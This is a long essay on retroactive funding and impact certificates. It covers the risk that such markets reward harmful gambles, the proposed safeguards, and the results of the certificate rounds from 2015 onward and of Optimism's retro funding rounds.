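However, the cap deprives good but risky projects of money. Suppose a project costs $15,000, has a 50% chance of producing $40,000 of value, and would do no harm if it failed. Its ex ante value is $20,000, so it is worth doing. Without the cap, an investor expects to receive $20,000 and funds it. With the cap, she gets at most $20,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. That averages at most $10,000, which is less than the project costs, so she doesn't fund it.

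More generally, suppose a harmless project has a chance *p* of producing value *V*. Its ex ante value is *pV*, but under the cap the investor expects only *p* × *pV*. To attract the investor, the project's ex ante value has to be at least 1/*p* times its cost, which is twice the cost when the chance of success is 50% and ten times the cost when it is 10%. Drescher thought impact markets most useful for projects that funders consider unlikely to succeed, but her cap discourages investment in these projects the most.

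The funder could instead pay the full ex post value of a success only if the project's ex ante value exceeded its cost. It could also deduct the expected harm from each payment. On average, the harmful project fails once for every success, and each failure does $200,000 of harm. Deducting that from a success worth $100,000 leaves nothing to pay.

Each of these rules requires an estimate of the ex ante value, which the funder might not make until after the project has gone well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warn that hindsight bias can easily make the estimate too high. Suppose a funder sees the harmful project succeed and concludes that the chance of harm was only 20%, when it was 50%. The funder would then estimate the ex ante value at plus $40,000. The table compares what an investor who foresees this mistake can expect to receive with what she can expect if the funder judges the risk correctly.

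| What the funder pays for a success | Harmful project (cost $20,000), risk judged correctly | Harmful project (cost $20,000), risk judged at 20% | Good project (cost $15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full value | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| No more than its ex ante value | Nothing | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Its full value, if the ex ante value exceeds the cost | Nothing | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Its full value, less expected harm | Nothing | $25,000 | $20,000 |

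Drescher's cap gives the best protection against hindsight bias. The investor only breaks even on the harmful project, so any delay would deter her. But it is also the only rule in the table under which the good project goes unfunded. Deducting expected harm seems a better compromise, though the funder has to estimate the probability and size of a harm that never happened. Making such estimates is much of the work of an ordinary grant decision, and retroactive funding was supposed to avoid that work.

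A_donor, a pseudonymous individual funder of alignment research, thought hindsight bias was manageable because retro funders know everything an ordinary funder knew and more, and someone can warn them about the bias. A_donor also thought dangerous projects are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. That is true when something goes wrong, but here the funder is judging a dangerous project that went well. Phil Trammell suggested recording people's predictions before the work begins, which would at least show the funder what people had feared at the time.

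People could also get round the cap by changing the project. Suppose an AI safety organisation starts a harmless project with an ex ante value of $60,000. Two years later, the project is clearly going to achieve nothing, so its certificate is almost worthless. If the organisation then switches to a plan that is equally likely to do $100,000 of good or $200,000 of harm, the certificate has a 50% chance of earning $60,000. Drescher's team replied that a certificate for one project doesn't cover a different one. Ofer answered that it might if its wording is vague, especially if it covers founding an organisation without listing what the organisation will do. Drescher agreed that certificates don't suit organisations and recommended using them for finished articles and papers.

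### Making someone pay for harm

Another approach is to make investors pay when a project does harm. A commenter on the post proposed that everyone who takes part in a project put down a deposit, which the retro funder can destroy if it decides the project did more harm than good. In the $20,000 example, the investor expects a profit of $30,000 and has an even chance of losing the deposit. Any deposit above $60,000 would therefore deter her, even if it is much smaller than the possible harm of $200,000.

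Deposits also burden harmless projects. If the investor in the good $15,000 project had to put down $60,000 for a year and required a 10% return, tying up the money would cost her $6,000. Her expected profit is only $5,000, so she would withdraw. Investing the deposit in shares until the evaluation would remove most of this cost. A smaller deposit for safer projects would also help, but someone would have to estimate each project's possible harm before it starts.

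With insurance, insurers would make that estimate. The people running a project would buy a policy that pays the whole cost of any harm, as judged later by a trusted board. A fair premium for the harmful project would be $100,000, far more than its certificate is worth, while the good project would pay almost nothing. People would have to buy the policy before starting work, because insuring a dangerous project after it has gone well costs very little. As a commenter noted, few people who start a project now expect to sell its impact later, so few would think of insuring it.

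Neither remedy works for the largest harms. An insurer with $10 million can't lose more than $10 million, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that costs that much and one that ends civilisation. For smaller harms, the board has to decide whether a project was harmful. Insurers would set premiums by what they expect the board to conclude, much as investors forecast what a retro funder will believe. If experts can't agree whether a piece of safety research did harm, the premium will depend largely on who sits on the board.

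A_donor suggested a penalty that needs no separate deposit. Retro funders could pay to mark a project as strongly harmful, which would reduce what its investors earn on all their other certificates. If only wealthy, identified investors could take part, they couldn't avoid the penalty by opening new accounts. By the same calculation as for the deposit, the penalty would deter an investor from the $20,000 project only if she stood to lose more than $60,000 on her other certificates. Ofer objected that investors would still risk only the money they had put into the market, and that funders would rarely use the penalty because people dislike imposing financial losses on others.

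Investors might also move to a market that doesn't require deposits or insurance, and one commenter expected them to. Another replied that charities and the final buyers would stay with the safer market, so investors who left would have nobody to sell to. This seems right as long as every buyer with money cares about the safeguards.

### Screening projects and refusing to buy

A market can also refuse to list dangerous projects, and some rounds have screened their applicants. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that screening requires capable people to run the market, which removes part of the market's appeal. But he thinks it is somewhat easier to tell whether a project could do harm than to predict whether it will work. He is probably right about conferences and training courses, but for research on advanced AI the two judgements may be about equally hard, because the reviewer has to foresee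 what other people will do with the results.

A member of Drescher's team asked whether a market could reward useful safety posts and leave out the hazardous ones. Ofer answered that this assumes the problem is already solved, because the difficulty is telling which posts are hazardous. Another commenter suggested that people post warnings about harmful projects, so that retroactive funders would see the warnings before buying certificates. Ofer replied that people in the field rarely criticise each other's work in public, and that a warning about a dangerous experiment can draw attention to the experiment.

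Retro funders can make reckless projects less attractive by announcing that they will never buy them. This works well if there is only one possible buyer and investors believe its announcement. With several buyers, the most permissive one matters most. An investor in the $20,000 project needs only a 40% chance that somebody will pay $100,000 if it succeeds. If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of being willing to buy it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be. Having many buyers protects investors in good projects when one funder disappears, but it also gives the owners of bad projects more chances to find a careless buyer.

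Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that new funders would adopt Drescher's cap, because a rule such as "you should buy impact that you like" is easier to explain and more likely to spread. If people can also sell certificates for recruiting new retroactive funders, the market will reward them for recruiting careless ones.

People who build an impact market have a similar conflict of interest. If the market does great good, they might sell certificates for having created it, and if it does great harm, they lose little. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted only prospective grants to pay for such work. Drescher's team had already accepted entries about impact markets in its current contest. It offered to exclude such entries from later rounds and said it would never enter its own work in a contest it was judging. It also argued that rewarding people who solve the market's problems makes the market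 safer, and that a complete ban would prevent this.

Drescher argued that a well-run market need only be less convenient for reckless people than their alternatives. She compared it to a bazaar whose owner worries about stolen goods. If security makes the bazaar less attractive to thieves than other places to sell, opening it doesn't increase theft. Anyone with money and a Twitter following can already offer a reward for dangerous work, and long-running prize contests haven't routinely led to catastrophes. Ofer replied that nobody was then offering retroactive rewards on a large scale for work on existential risk, so reckless people had no comparable alternative. A successful market might also inspire competitors with weaker safeguards.

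### The comparison with start-ups

Ordinary investors don't pay for all the harm their companies do either. If a start-up fails, its shareholders lose only what they invested, however much damage it did to other people. A commenter named Austin asked why impact markets should need safeguards that companies don't have. He expected them to do better than ordinary markets, because the final buyers of certificates at least want to do good. Laws against pollution and the mistreatment of workers would apply to both kinds of market.

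Other defenders of impact markets pointed out that limited liability has benefits. A_donor argued that societies adopted it because individuals are too cautious, and that being too afraid of harm would also have serious downsides. Another commenter wanted a comparison of the market's drawbacks and benefits, which the post doesn't give. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt conclude that launching impact markets would do more harm than good, but they describe this conclusion as not robust.

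Cotton-Barratt replied that start-ups usually do something that grows if it works and stops if it doesn't, and people they harm can sue. He was more worried about projects whose effects last even if nobody continues them. A company that sells a faulty test for AI models will probably lose customers and can withdraw the test, but a researcher who publishes a way of making models more capable can't take it back. Cotton-Barratt was more open to markets for activities that people can repeat or expand. Drescher, however, thought certificates suited articles and papers best, because their authorship is clear and the work has a definite end. Articles and papers are hard to withdraw once people have read them.

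Ofer also pointed out that impact markets would pay for things that companies don't. At present it can be impossible to make a fortune by publishing an important insight into how to build advanced AI, or a list of the most dangerous experiments in virology, but an impact market could change that. A certificate might add little to the incentive to build more capable AI, because people who want to do that can already start a company. Astral Codex Ten adds that many businesses make the world worse, and that charities should hold themselves to a higher standard.

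The comparison would favour certificates if they drew investors away from harmful companies, but it would favour the critics if certificates replaced grants from careful foundations. At first, certificates for AI safety would probably replace grants more than they would draw in such investors, since most of the likely buyers already make grants.

### Retroactive funding without resale

A certificate's price can't fall below zero, and deposits and insurance offset this only up to the amount of money behind them. The assumption that investors care only about profit is weaker. Many early investors are altruists, and some can only donate their winnings, so they have reasons to avoid a project that could do serious harm. But the scheme is supposed to grow by attracting people who want a return, so the assumption becomes more realistic as the scheme succeeds. The remaining assumption, that the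 retro funder will pay for good results without counting the risks, is the one the funder has the most control over. It can decide to count the risks, but this works only if it can estimate them and investors believe that other buyers will count them too.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt say their argument applies to retrospective funding in general, "especially but not exclusively" where people can resell impact. It would therefore still apply if a funder dropped certificates and paid researchers directly for finished work. A researcher who spends $20,000 of her own savings on the harmful project faces the same odds as the investor. She has an even chance of a $100,000 payment and pays nothing towards the harm if it goes wrong.

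However, she has to find the $20,000 herself, and she can't raise it by selling shares to strangers who don't care about the risk. Her name is on the work, and she probably knows more about the danger than an investor would. Without a resale market, a speculator also can't buy the project in the hope that a less careful funder will appear in ten years. Direct payment therefore reduces the problem a good deal, but mostly because it brings in less money, which also means less funding for good projects.

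If nobody expects the payment, it encourages neither harmful gambles nor good work. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also said their criticism didn't apply to explicitly dividing credit among contributors, and they supported experiments with this. An ordinary grant has some of the same asymmetry, because a researcher doesn't pay for the damage if her project goes badly. But the funder considers the risk before any work begins. The researcher also gains less from a gamble because her salary is the same whether the result is modest or spectacular, although a spectacular result would help her get the next grant.

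## What the certificate rounds of 2015 to 2026 found

Organizers of certificate rounds did not report any project like the $20,000 gamble. They had trouble because few investors took part, judging finished work took a long time for the sums involved, and many participants found the rules confusing. Most projects raised a few thousand dollars or less, so nobody had much to gain from a dangerous scheme.

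### The Impact Purchase

In 2015, Christiano and Grace had $10,000 to spend on finished projects. They planned to buy no more than about half the credit for each project and leave the rest with the people who had done the work.

The first round drew eight applications, including research, teaching, party planning and a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. According to *Impact purchase first round results*, the buyers did not try to value three of the applications. They couldn't tell how much good one applicant's mentoring had done, and Christiano was involved in the programme where another had taught. The third applicant had got other people to translate some papers, and her contribution was hard to separate from theirs.

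From the remaining five, they bought half of Kuhn's review for $600. The review examined the effectiveness of donation matching, in which a large donor promises to match what others give. They spent the other $400 on 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for readers of an online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

Christiano and Grace compared such different things by estimating how much money each had led effective altruists to give. They guessed that groups connected with the movement raised about $500,000 a year through matching, and that a full understanding of how matching works would add $6,000 a year. Kuhn's review supplied perhaps a thirtieth of that understanding and would be useful for three years, so they valued it at $600. For the parties, they counted $15 for each of 1,300 guests and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit, or about $5,000.

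They paid the equivalent of $1,200 for the whole review, twice their own estimate. This didn't matter, because they used the estimates only to rank the projects. Even if every figure was too low by the same factor, they would still have bought the same two projects.

In later rounds, Christiano and Grace applied the method to a wide range of work. For a blog post about finding a better-paid job, they contacted a handful of readers whom the author thought he had helped. They guessed that the post had raised people's earnings by $200,000 and valued it at a tenth of that. Another applicant had given 25 young children a ninety-minute computer science lesson. Christiano and Grace imagined repeating the lesson two million times, compared the result with a trillion dollars of research funding, and valued the lesson at $5. They called this evaluation ridiculous and said they had done it to see how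 it would turn out.

They also found it hard to evaluate projects quickly enough to be worthwhile when they were spending so little. If two people each spend two hours evaluating a project and their time is worth $50 an hour, five evaluations cost $1,000, as much as the round spent on certificates.

The second round had twelve applications and one purchase. Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean had founded an effective altruism group in Melbourne, and the buyers paid $1,000 for a seventieth of it. *Impact purchase round 2* values the wider Melbourne community at about $100,000 a year for at least five years and credits the formal group with 10% of that, or at least $50,000. The buyers settled on $70,000. They based the 10% on a few conversations that left them with what they called a vague intuitive feeling.

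Buyers in these rounds mostly declined to pay for effects that had not yet appeared, such as influence on people who might act differently later. Much of the AI safety research of 2015 would have failed that test, because it was about systems that did not exist at the time.

In the third round, two other people bought certificates: Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later helped write the warning about harmful projects, and a donor who goes by Larks. Their purchases give a rare chance to compare what different buyers would pay for the same work.

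| Work | Christiano and Grace's price for the whole | Another buyer's price for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The Melbourne group | $119,000 | $50,000 |
| The parties | About $13,000 | About $10,000 |
| The donation matching review | $1,200 | $1,200 |

Both Melbourne prices come from the third round, after Christiano and Grace had published their reasoning. They still paid more than twice Cotton-Barratt's price, and had raised their own price by 70% since the previous round. They were also the first to resell impact certificates, receiving $700 for certificates that had cost them $800.

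The application closest to AI safety was a chapter of João Fabiano's doctoral thesis on moral enhancement and the complexity of human values. Christiano and Grace were sceptical and made no detailed estimate. Larks thought the chapter very valuable. He considered how long MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, would have taken to write something similar, and what its researchers cost. He then reduced his estimate substantially because the chapter was part of a thesis, though he wasn't sure how to account for that. He did not buy a share.

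Pricing research by its replacement cost is much easier than estimating its effect on the risk of catastrophe. But this method assumes that the institute's own research is worth what donors pay for it, which is much of what a retro funder would want to find out.

By late 2015, Christiano and Grace had spent only half of their $10,000. For the last $5,000, they dropped the auction that had given sellers a reason to name honest prices. Sellers now wrote one sentence about their work, named a price and expected some haggling. In *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015), Christiano explained that encouraging honesty had made the process much more burdensome for everyone, and could never work very well with several rounds and several buyers. Sellers who expect other buyers later have a reason to ask for a higher price.

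In *Rounds 1 – 5*, Christiano and Grace (2015) also discussed their difficulties with bias, joint projects and finding participants. There seems to be no public record of what the final $5,000 bought.

### Eighteen forecasting projects

In early 2023, Alexander ran a round with the team behind Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Unlike the Impact Purchase, this round had investors. People proposed forecasting projects, and investors bid for shares in them in March. Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful projects six months later, and an anonymous donor offered another $20,000 if there was enough good work to buy.

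Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. In September, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and the organisers offered to buy every certificate at the median estimate. The medians added up to $21,125. At those prices, 17 of the 18 projects lost money for their investors.

Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold then decided to pay $10,000 more than the medians for two projects they especially liked. That made both profitable and brought the total to $31,125.

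| Project | Price of the whole project in the auction | Organisers' final price for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students | About $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Manifolio, a tool that works out how much to bet | About $5,300 | $9,200 |
| Rhys-Bernard's study of long-run forecasts | About $3,000 | $2,000 |
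| All 18 projects | About $45,000 | $31,125 |

Investors' $33,220 did not buy every share, because some founders kept part of their certificates. At the prices investors paid, the full certificates for all 18 projects would have cost about $45,000. The average share therefore lost more than half its value when valued at the judges' medians, and about 30% after the organisers' extra payments.

One project accounted for more than a third of the value that the judges found. Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, planned workshops on rationality and effective altruism, expecting about ten students, and got sixty. Benjamin Cosman had bought the whole certificate for $300 and received $7,500, 25 times what he paid. Investors paid $32,920 for the other 17 projects, which the judges valued at $13,625.

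Morawski exceeded expectations more than any other founder, but he earned nothing from his success because he had sold his entire stake. Alexander invited him to get in touch about recovering some of his other expenses.

Alexander also estimated the classes' value from the number of effective altruists they might produce. Over three years they might reach 180 students, of whom 5%, or nine, might become committed effective altruists. About half of those would have found the movement anyway. Of the remaining four, one might pledge a tenth of her lifetime income and another might take up a useful career, and each could do $100,000 of good. He thought the classes might be worth $100,000 on this reasoning, but most of the judges valued them at between $5,000 and $10,000.

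He noticed that this kind of calculation makes education and movement-building look far better than every other kind of grant. A reader thought it was close to parody for a panel of rationalists to value rationality classes so highly without evidence of what the students later did. Alexander replied that he would have predicted a few people turning up once, so sixty students for a year was a very good result. Retro funders of AI safety training would have the same problem, since many belong to the community the training is meant to enlarge.

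Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid with so few people involved. Chen had invested in Manifolio, judged it, helped pay for it and ran the site it served. Alexander allowed this, partly because the round was a test and partly because Chen was giving away more than he gained. In AI safety, many of the people best able to judge a project have worked with its founders or compete with them for money.

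### Where investors and judges disagreed

Investors put the most money, $8,000, into a plan to subsidise betting on Polymarket, where people trade predictions for real money. The project did what it had promised, but the judges couldn't see what it added to the trading already happening there.

One commenter pointed out that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the $8,000. Excluding that money, investors spent about $26,000, which compares much better with the judged value, but outside investors had put only about $600 into the best-funded project.

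No investor backed the Base Rate Times, which presents forecasts from prediction markets in the style of a newspaper, at the $20,000 valuation its founder, Marcel, had set. He built it with his own money, and the organisers later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the round. The investors were right to refuse, since they would have lost 70% of their money at his price. Alexander still regretted the outcome. He said that in an ordinary round, Marcel could have asked for a grant of up to $6,000 to cover his costs.

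The auction required founders to predict what the judges would think of their work. Morawski set his price much too low, and Marcel set his much too high. The organisers liked a reader's suggestion that every founder sell a fixed share, such as 75%, so that the auction would only have to find the price.

Another suggestion was that the judges write down their first impressions before the auction. A short note about the Polymarket plan might have saved $8,000. Alexander answered that his previous grants round had attracted 500 applications, and that writing about each would take longer than judging them the ordinary way. He also hoped a real market would have dozens of buyers, so investors would not need to guess the tastes of a few people.

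One commenter argued that having a single buyer raises the funder's costs. Investors want a higher return if they might misjudge what the funder likes, so the funder has to pay them extra to guess preferences it already knows. With many buyers whose tastes differ, a good project is likely to suit at least one of them, and investors can worry less about what any one buyer likes.

### One judge's $50,000

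Devansh Mehta was using hypercerts to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India, and had not finished when five judges valued his work. Four of them suggested fairly low payments, and the median of all five recommendations was $1,000. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, who had become a judge as Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the other four together assigned to all 18 projects.

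Abramovitch thought there was a 5 to 10% chance that the project would turn out to be worth more than $1 million. His $50,000 figure was the expected value of a 5% chance of $1 million. One commenter found it ludicrous to say that the existing designs and code were certainly worth $50,000, but thought a 5% chance of $1 million fairly reasonable.

The judges' instructions allowed this, since they were to consider an unfinished project's current state and what it suggested about future results. Alexander felt that the round had failed both Mehta and the idea of impact markets. He had hoped to reward good work after it was done, but had ended up forecasting, with the usual human doubts about strange and ambitious plans.

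The average of the five judges' figures would have been at least $10,000, ten times the median. In an open market, Abramovitch could have bought the certificate for up to $50,000. Using the median protects the retro funder from a single overenthusiastic judge, but it gives almost nothing to a project that one judge in five considers a promising long shot. Much theoretical AI safety research probably divides panels this way.

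Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor, Carl Saldanha, a choice between taking the $1,000 and keeping the certificate until the project succeeded or failed. Alexander would then pay nothing if it failed, or what he thought it was worth, up to $10,000, if it succeeded. The cap made waiting unattractive, because even at Abramovitch's odds, a 5 to 10% chance of $10,000 is worth only $500 to $1,000.

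A project that had raised $540 had a different problem. Its leader had promised code, data and a paper, but released none of them within the six months. He admitted that he had overestimated how much of his time $540 could buy, and that he tends to start well and then move on to something new. An investor with a few hundred dollars at stake has little reason to press him to finish.

Alexander gave the round 4 out of 10, and Chen said he might have given it 6. Nobody found a way to cheat, and some of the projects were good. But Alexander thought it damning that he and Chen disagreed with so many of the investors' choices, since the market was supposed to find projects that its final funders would value. He also called the market fake in many ways, since it had one buyer, a fixed sale date and a limited pot of money.

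Those limits make the round weak evidence about what a large market would do. They also made the investors' task easier than it would be in AI safety, because the topic was narrow, the main funder was a well-known blogger and the wait was six months. Most investors still misjudged what the panel would pay.

### From accredited investors to charitable dollars

Only accredited investors could buy shares in the 2023 round. American securities rules define these as people rich enough to take part in private investments, roughly those who earn more than $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million. Most forecasters, students and junior researchers don't qualify, though they may know a great deal about small projects. Chen wanted to open later rounds to them.

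Tax was another obstacle. A reader with a marginal tax rate of about 50% said he could give nearly twice as much by donating to a charity and claiming the deduction, which was not available for buying certificates.

Alexander saw a problem with extending the deduction to certificates. A rich person could put a year's income into certificates for a homeless shelter that always delivers what it promises, deduct the whole sum, and get it all back from the retro funder. She might then pay about 20% in capital gains tax instead of 35% in income tax.

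For the 2024 round, Manifund used charitable dollars, which investors could give away but not withdraw. Anyone could now invest.

The change also removed the chance of personal profit that was supposed to attract skilled investors. The remaining investors were donors who enjoyed the exercise or wanted more to give away. One commenter, who had discussed the design with Alexander at length, worried that these investors were taking more risk than ordinary donors without any extra return.

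### Monthly valuations and automated trading

Manifund tested three design changes in a smaller round, the Manifold Community Fund, and kept almost none of them. The fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects for Manifold's users from November 2023 to February 2024.

Evaluators now made an offer for each certificate every month. Founders found the comments useful, but nobody accepted an offer before the last month. The offers covered only the work done so far, and owners expected the finished project to be worth more. Evaluating was also slow and not much fun. Fewer of Manifold's staff took part each time, and the final valuations came a month late. A retro funder who planned to reassess hundreds of AI safety projects every year would need to pay its evaluators or find some other way to keep them interested.

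The second change was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. In earlier rounds, an owner who wanted to sell had to find a buyer, and hardly anyone traded after the first auction. The program increased trading, but all the certificates ended up overpriced.

Manifund suspected that this was because the program did not allow short selling, which lets people profit from a fall in the price of something they don't own. People who thought a certificate was too expensive could only sell what they already held or stay away, so the optimists set the price. The program also needed an initial stock of certificates and dollars, which artificially raised the projects' starting values.

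The third change was to drop the auction, which many people had found hard to understand, but people ended up more confused than before. A founder now chose one sum to raise and one price. If she asked for too much, she might get nothing, and if she asked for little, she gave up the chance of more. In an auction, she could have set a low minimum and let investors bid higher.

The best projects in the round had received no money from investors. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

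ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, ran an essay competition that ended in early 2024. It offered $6,000 in prizes for bold predictions about China's future. Investors could buy shares in the essays through impact certificates, but none did. The competition drew fewer entries than the organisers had hoped for, and the certificates confused the writers.

Manifund gave its work on certificates 7 out of 10 in its review of 2023, published while some of these rounds were still running. It said the certificates worked as intended but did not yet have a use that enough people wanted.

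### Rounds that included AI safety

Manifund had already tried certificates for essays on AI. According to the EA Forum, on 31 March 2023 it announced certificates for entries to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews contest. Manifund did not secure an official partnership in time. Few authors submitted essays through its site, and none of them won.

Drescher's project became AI Safety Impact Markets, which has also used the name GiveWiki. She wanted to help independent researchers and very small groups, whose grants are too small to justify a large foundation's time. A foundation could fund them without vetting them closely, but that would attract frauds. Donors who know a few of these people well could vet them instead.

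The platform encouraged such donors to make their donations public so others could use them as a guide. It also asked users how much they expected to give each year and published only the total. In Drescher's plan, independent evaluators would award impact credits to people who had backed a successful project early. Governments and foundations could then buy the credits in bulk, much as companies buy carbon credits.

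She also wanted to stop donors from waiting for one another, so the platform's auction gave people a reason to come in early.

In 2023, the credits were still a plan and users could not make a profit. Drescher hoped that standard credits would one day trade as commodities, like gold, so that each project would not have to register with the American securities regulator. Until then, the platform could show whether donors would share what they knew, but not whether the promise of a later payment would bring new money into AI safety.

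The largest test that included AI safety came with Alexander's 2024 grants. He gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let the applicants he had turned down sell certificates. More than 50 proposals went on sale. Five funders said they might buy certificates from successful projects a year later: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the next round of Alexander's own grants. Together they gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. According to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund were the two interested in AI safety.

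Some of the proposals Manifund's staff recommended concerned AI. One was an online game in which players try to tell a language model from a person, which might help researchers study deception by AI systems. Another was a video series with an episode on the dangers of AI. A third was to give out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Bangalore, because several people had said the novel led them to alignment research. A staff member put $50 into the video series and $50 into the book giveaway to show his interest.

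Investors funded 12 projects with about $50,000 in total, or roughly $4,200 each, compared with an average of about $41,000 for Alexander's direct grants. At the prices investors paid, the 12 projects had a combined valuation of about $200,000, so the founders kept around three-quarters of their certificates.

Much of the $50,000 came from volunteers investing a sponsor's money. The market had attracted little attention by the halfway point, so Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave each $500 to invest. One did so well in the online discussions that the sponsor, Anton Makiievskyi, gave him another $5,000. The volunteers helped allocate about $17,000, a third of the $50,000 if all of it went to certificates.

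The volunteers wrote thoughtful comments, and the 17 who answered a survey rated their enjoyment at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Most projects needed more than $500, so the volunteers had to coordinate, and few did so well. Some also found the auction, the valuations and the later payments extremely confusing.

Manifund thought the round's breadth made investing harder. Earlier rounds had covered one subject, while this one ranged from biotechnology to chicken law, and the guidance was more or less to aim for what the five funders wanted. The funders had large budgets, but investors couldn't tell how much would go to certificates. Alexander had also already given grants to the applications that looked best, so they were no longer available to investors.

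### Waiting for the judges

The funders had agreed to judge finished projects as they would judge new proposals, allowing for the chance of success. In 2025, Alexander decided in *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* that this promise was "meaningless/underspecified", because the evaluators would now have a track record to look at, which a new proposal doesn't have.

Alexander considered two solutions. The evaluators could say how much they thought each result was worth, or someone could disguise the finished projects as new charities and see how much the evaluators would give them. He thought the second was closer to what he had promised, but couldn't see how to do it.

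The choice could make a large difference to investors. Suppose the $20,000 conference in Alexander's example turned out to be worth $100,000 to a funder. Under the original rule, the funder would still pay $40,000. If evaluators were asked only what the result was worth, they might say $100,000. In 2024, investors had decided what to pay without knowing that the rule might change.

In October 2025, Alexander announced his next grants, to 42 of 654 applicants. He added in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he had not got to the impact certificates yet and would announce those results once he had them. It is unclear whether he has since done so.

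By then, investors had waited about nineteen months for payments they had expected after twelve. At a required return of 10% a year, the delay raises the smallest acceptable payment for the conference only slightly, from $44,000 to about $46,500. It probably does more damage to investors' confidence, because these buyers were established and supported the scheme, and Alexander had the longest record with certificates of any of them. An investor asked to wait until 2046 for a verdict on an AI safety paper would have reason to doubt that buyers will pay on time.

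### Manifund's change of mind

After the rounds of early 2024, Manifund was less excited about certificates. It had struggled to interest investors and had not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. For AI safety, it was returning to regranting, with about $1.6 million for six experts to give away. That was about 30 times the total investors had put into the 12 projects they backed in the 2024 market, only some of which could have concerned AI.

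Manifund had begun regranting partly because certificates left its staff with so little to do. After the first auction in 2023, they had to wait six months for the projects to finish. Meanwhile, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested that they organise regranting and introduced them to a donor.

In 2026, the Manifund retrospective's author proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference about the world after advanced AI. He expected some interest because Christiano, Alexander and Habryka were among the speakers, but nobody signed up.

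The retrospective concludes that small tests did not prove the value of impact markets, though Manifund had hoped they would. At that scale, the benefits did not justify the complication. A round has to explain its rules, recruit investors, track who owns what and spend time or money on judging, and this work and expense don't shrink much when the projects are tiny. The author thinks language models may have made it cheaper to price unusual assets, which would help.

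He still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate large-scale philanthropy. Markets already coordinate tens of thousands of people and trillions of dollars in the technology industry, and he wants AI safety to work the same way. He thinks now is a good time to try again because fortunes from AI are flowing into philanthropy. But investors and judges in the small rounds also disagreed about what was valuable, and more money would not settle that. More buyers and professional investors might help, but no round has yet had enough of either to test this.

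Readers of the retrospective also disagreed about whether the idea had a future. One thought the title made impact markets sound defunct. The author replied that many people he knew were pessimistic and that he was still hopeful, but not going "full steam ahead" with impact markets. Another reader, whose charity runs health clinics, said he still didn't entirely understand how an impact market would work.

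Manifund planned to restart with demonstrations using pretend dollars. Its staff would publish estimates of what had been impactful, perhaps comparing intermediary funds first and individual charities later, and try to persuade donors that these estimates were better than anyone else's. This would test the evaluation step, which had caused a lot of trouble in every round that reached it, but not whether investors would risk real money on the results.

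## What retroactive funding of open-source software found

The certificate rounds were too small to show how people behave when a retroactive payment is large enough to compete hard for. Optimism's rounds were much larger. The first four totaled over $100 million, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025).

Optimism's blockchain network is a group of computers that keep a shared public record of transactions. Users pay a fee to add to the record. Much of the software behind the network is a public good, meaning that it is free to use and one person's use leaves no less for others. The people who write this software often earn little from it, even when companies that use it earn a lot.

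### The Results Oracle

Start-up founders can raise money early because investors hope to profit when someone buys the company. The 2021 proposal aimed to give open-source projects a similar prospect through payments from a body of voters called the Results Oracle. In *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Buterin admitted that people would still disagree about what had been useful. But he thought ordinary voting could judge the past reasonably well, and that judging the future was much harder. He suggested starting with 20 to 50 hand-picked voters with technical skill and long experience of the network.

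The oracle could pay one person, split the money among several contributors, or offer to buy a project's tokens. If a project had 1,000 tokens and the oracle awarded it $100,000, the oracle would make a standing offer to buy any token for $100. If nobody sold and the oracle later awarded another $50,000, the offer would rise to $150. A token owner who expected more awards could wait to sell. If two groups issued rival tokens for the same project, the oracle would have to decide whose division of the credit was fairer.

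Optimism promised to fund this with its profits from sequencing (ordering users' transactions for a fee), but it had no such profits yet. The rounds that followed paid projects and individuals directly, so they tested whether voters can judge finished work, but not whether investors will pay for it in advance.

### Voting on whole projects

Optimism changed its method in almost every round.

| Round | Work it paid for | What voters judged | Payment rule |
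|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Early contributions to the network | Projects | Sum of the square roots of votes |
| 2 (2023) | Mainly core software | Projects | Mean vote |
| 3 (2023–24) | Four broad categories | Projects | Median vote, with at least 17 votes |
| 4 (2024) | Applications on the network | Metrics | Median, with a cap and a minimum |
| 5 (2024) | Core software | Projects, in groups of 20 to 30 | Median vote |
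| 6 (2024) | Governance | Projects | Voters could choose steeper distributions |
| 7 (2025) | Applications and developer tools | Algorithms | Monthly scores from an algorithm |

In Optimism's first round, 22 voters divided $1 million among 58 of the 106 nominated projects. Each project's score was the sum of the square roots of the votes it got from each voter, and money was divided in proportion to the scores. If ten voters gave one project nine votes each and two voters gave another nine each, the scores would be 30 and 6, so the first project would get five times as much money. Squaring the scores, as the funding platform Gitcoin does, would give it 25 times as much. The top project in the round received exactly three times as much as the 25th. In his *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), Buterin attributed the even results to the lack of squaring.

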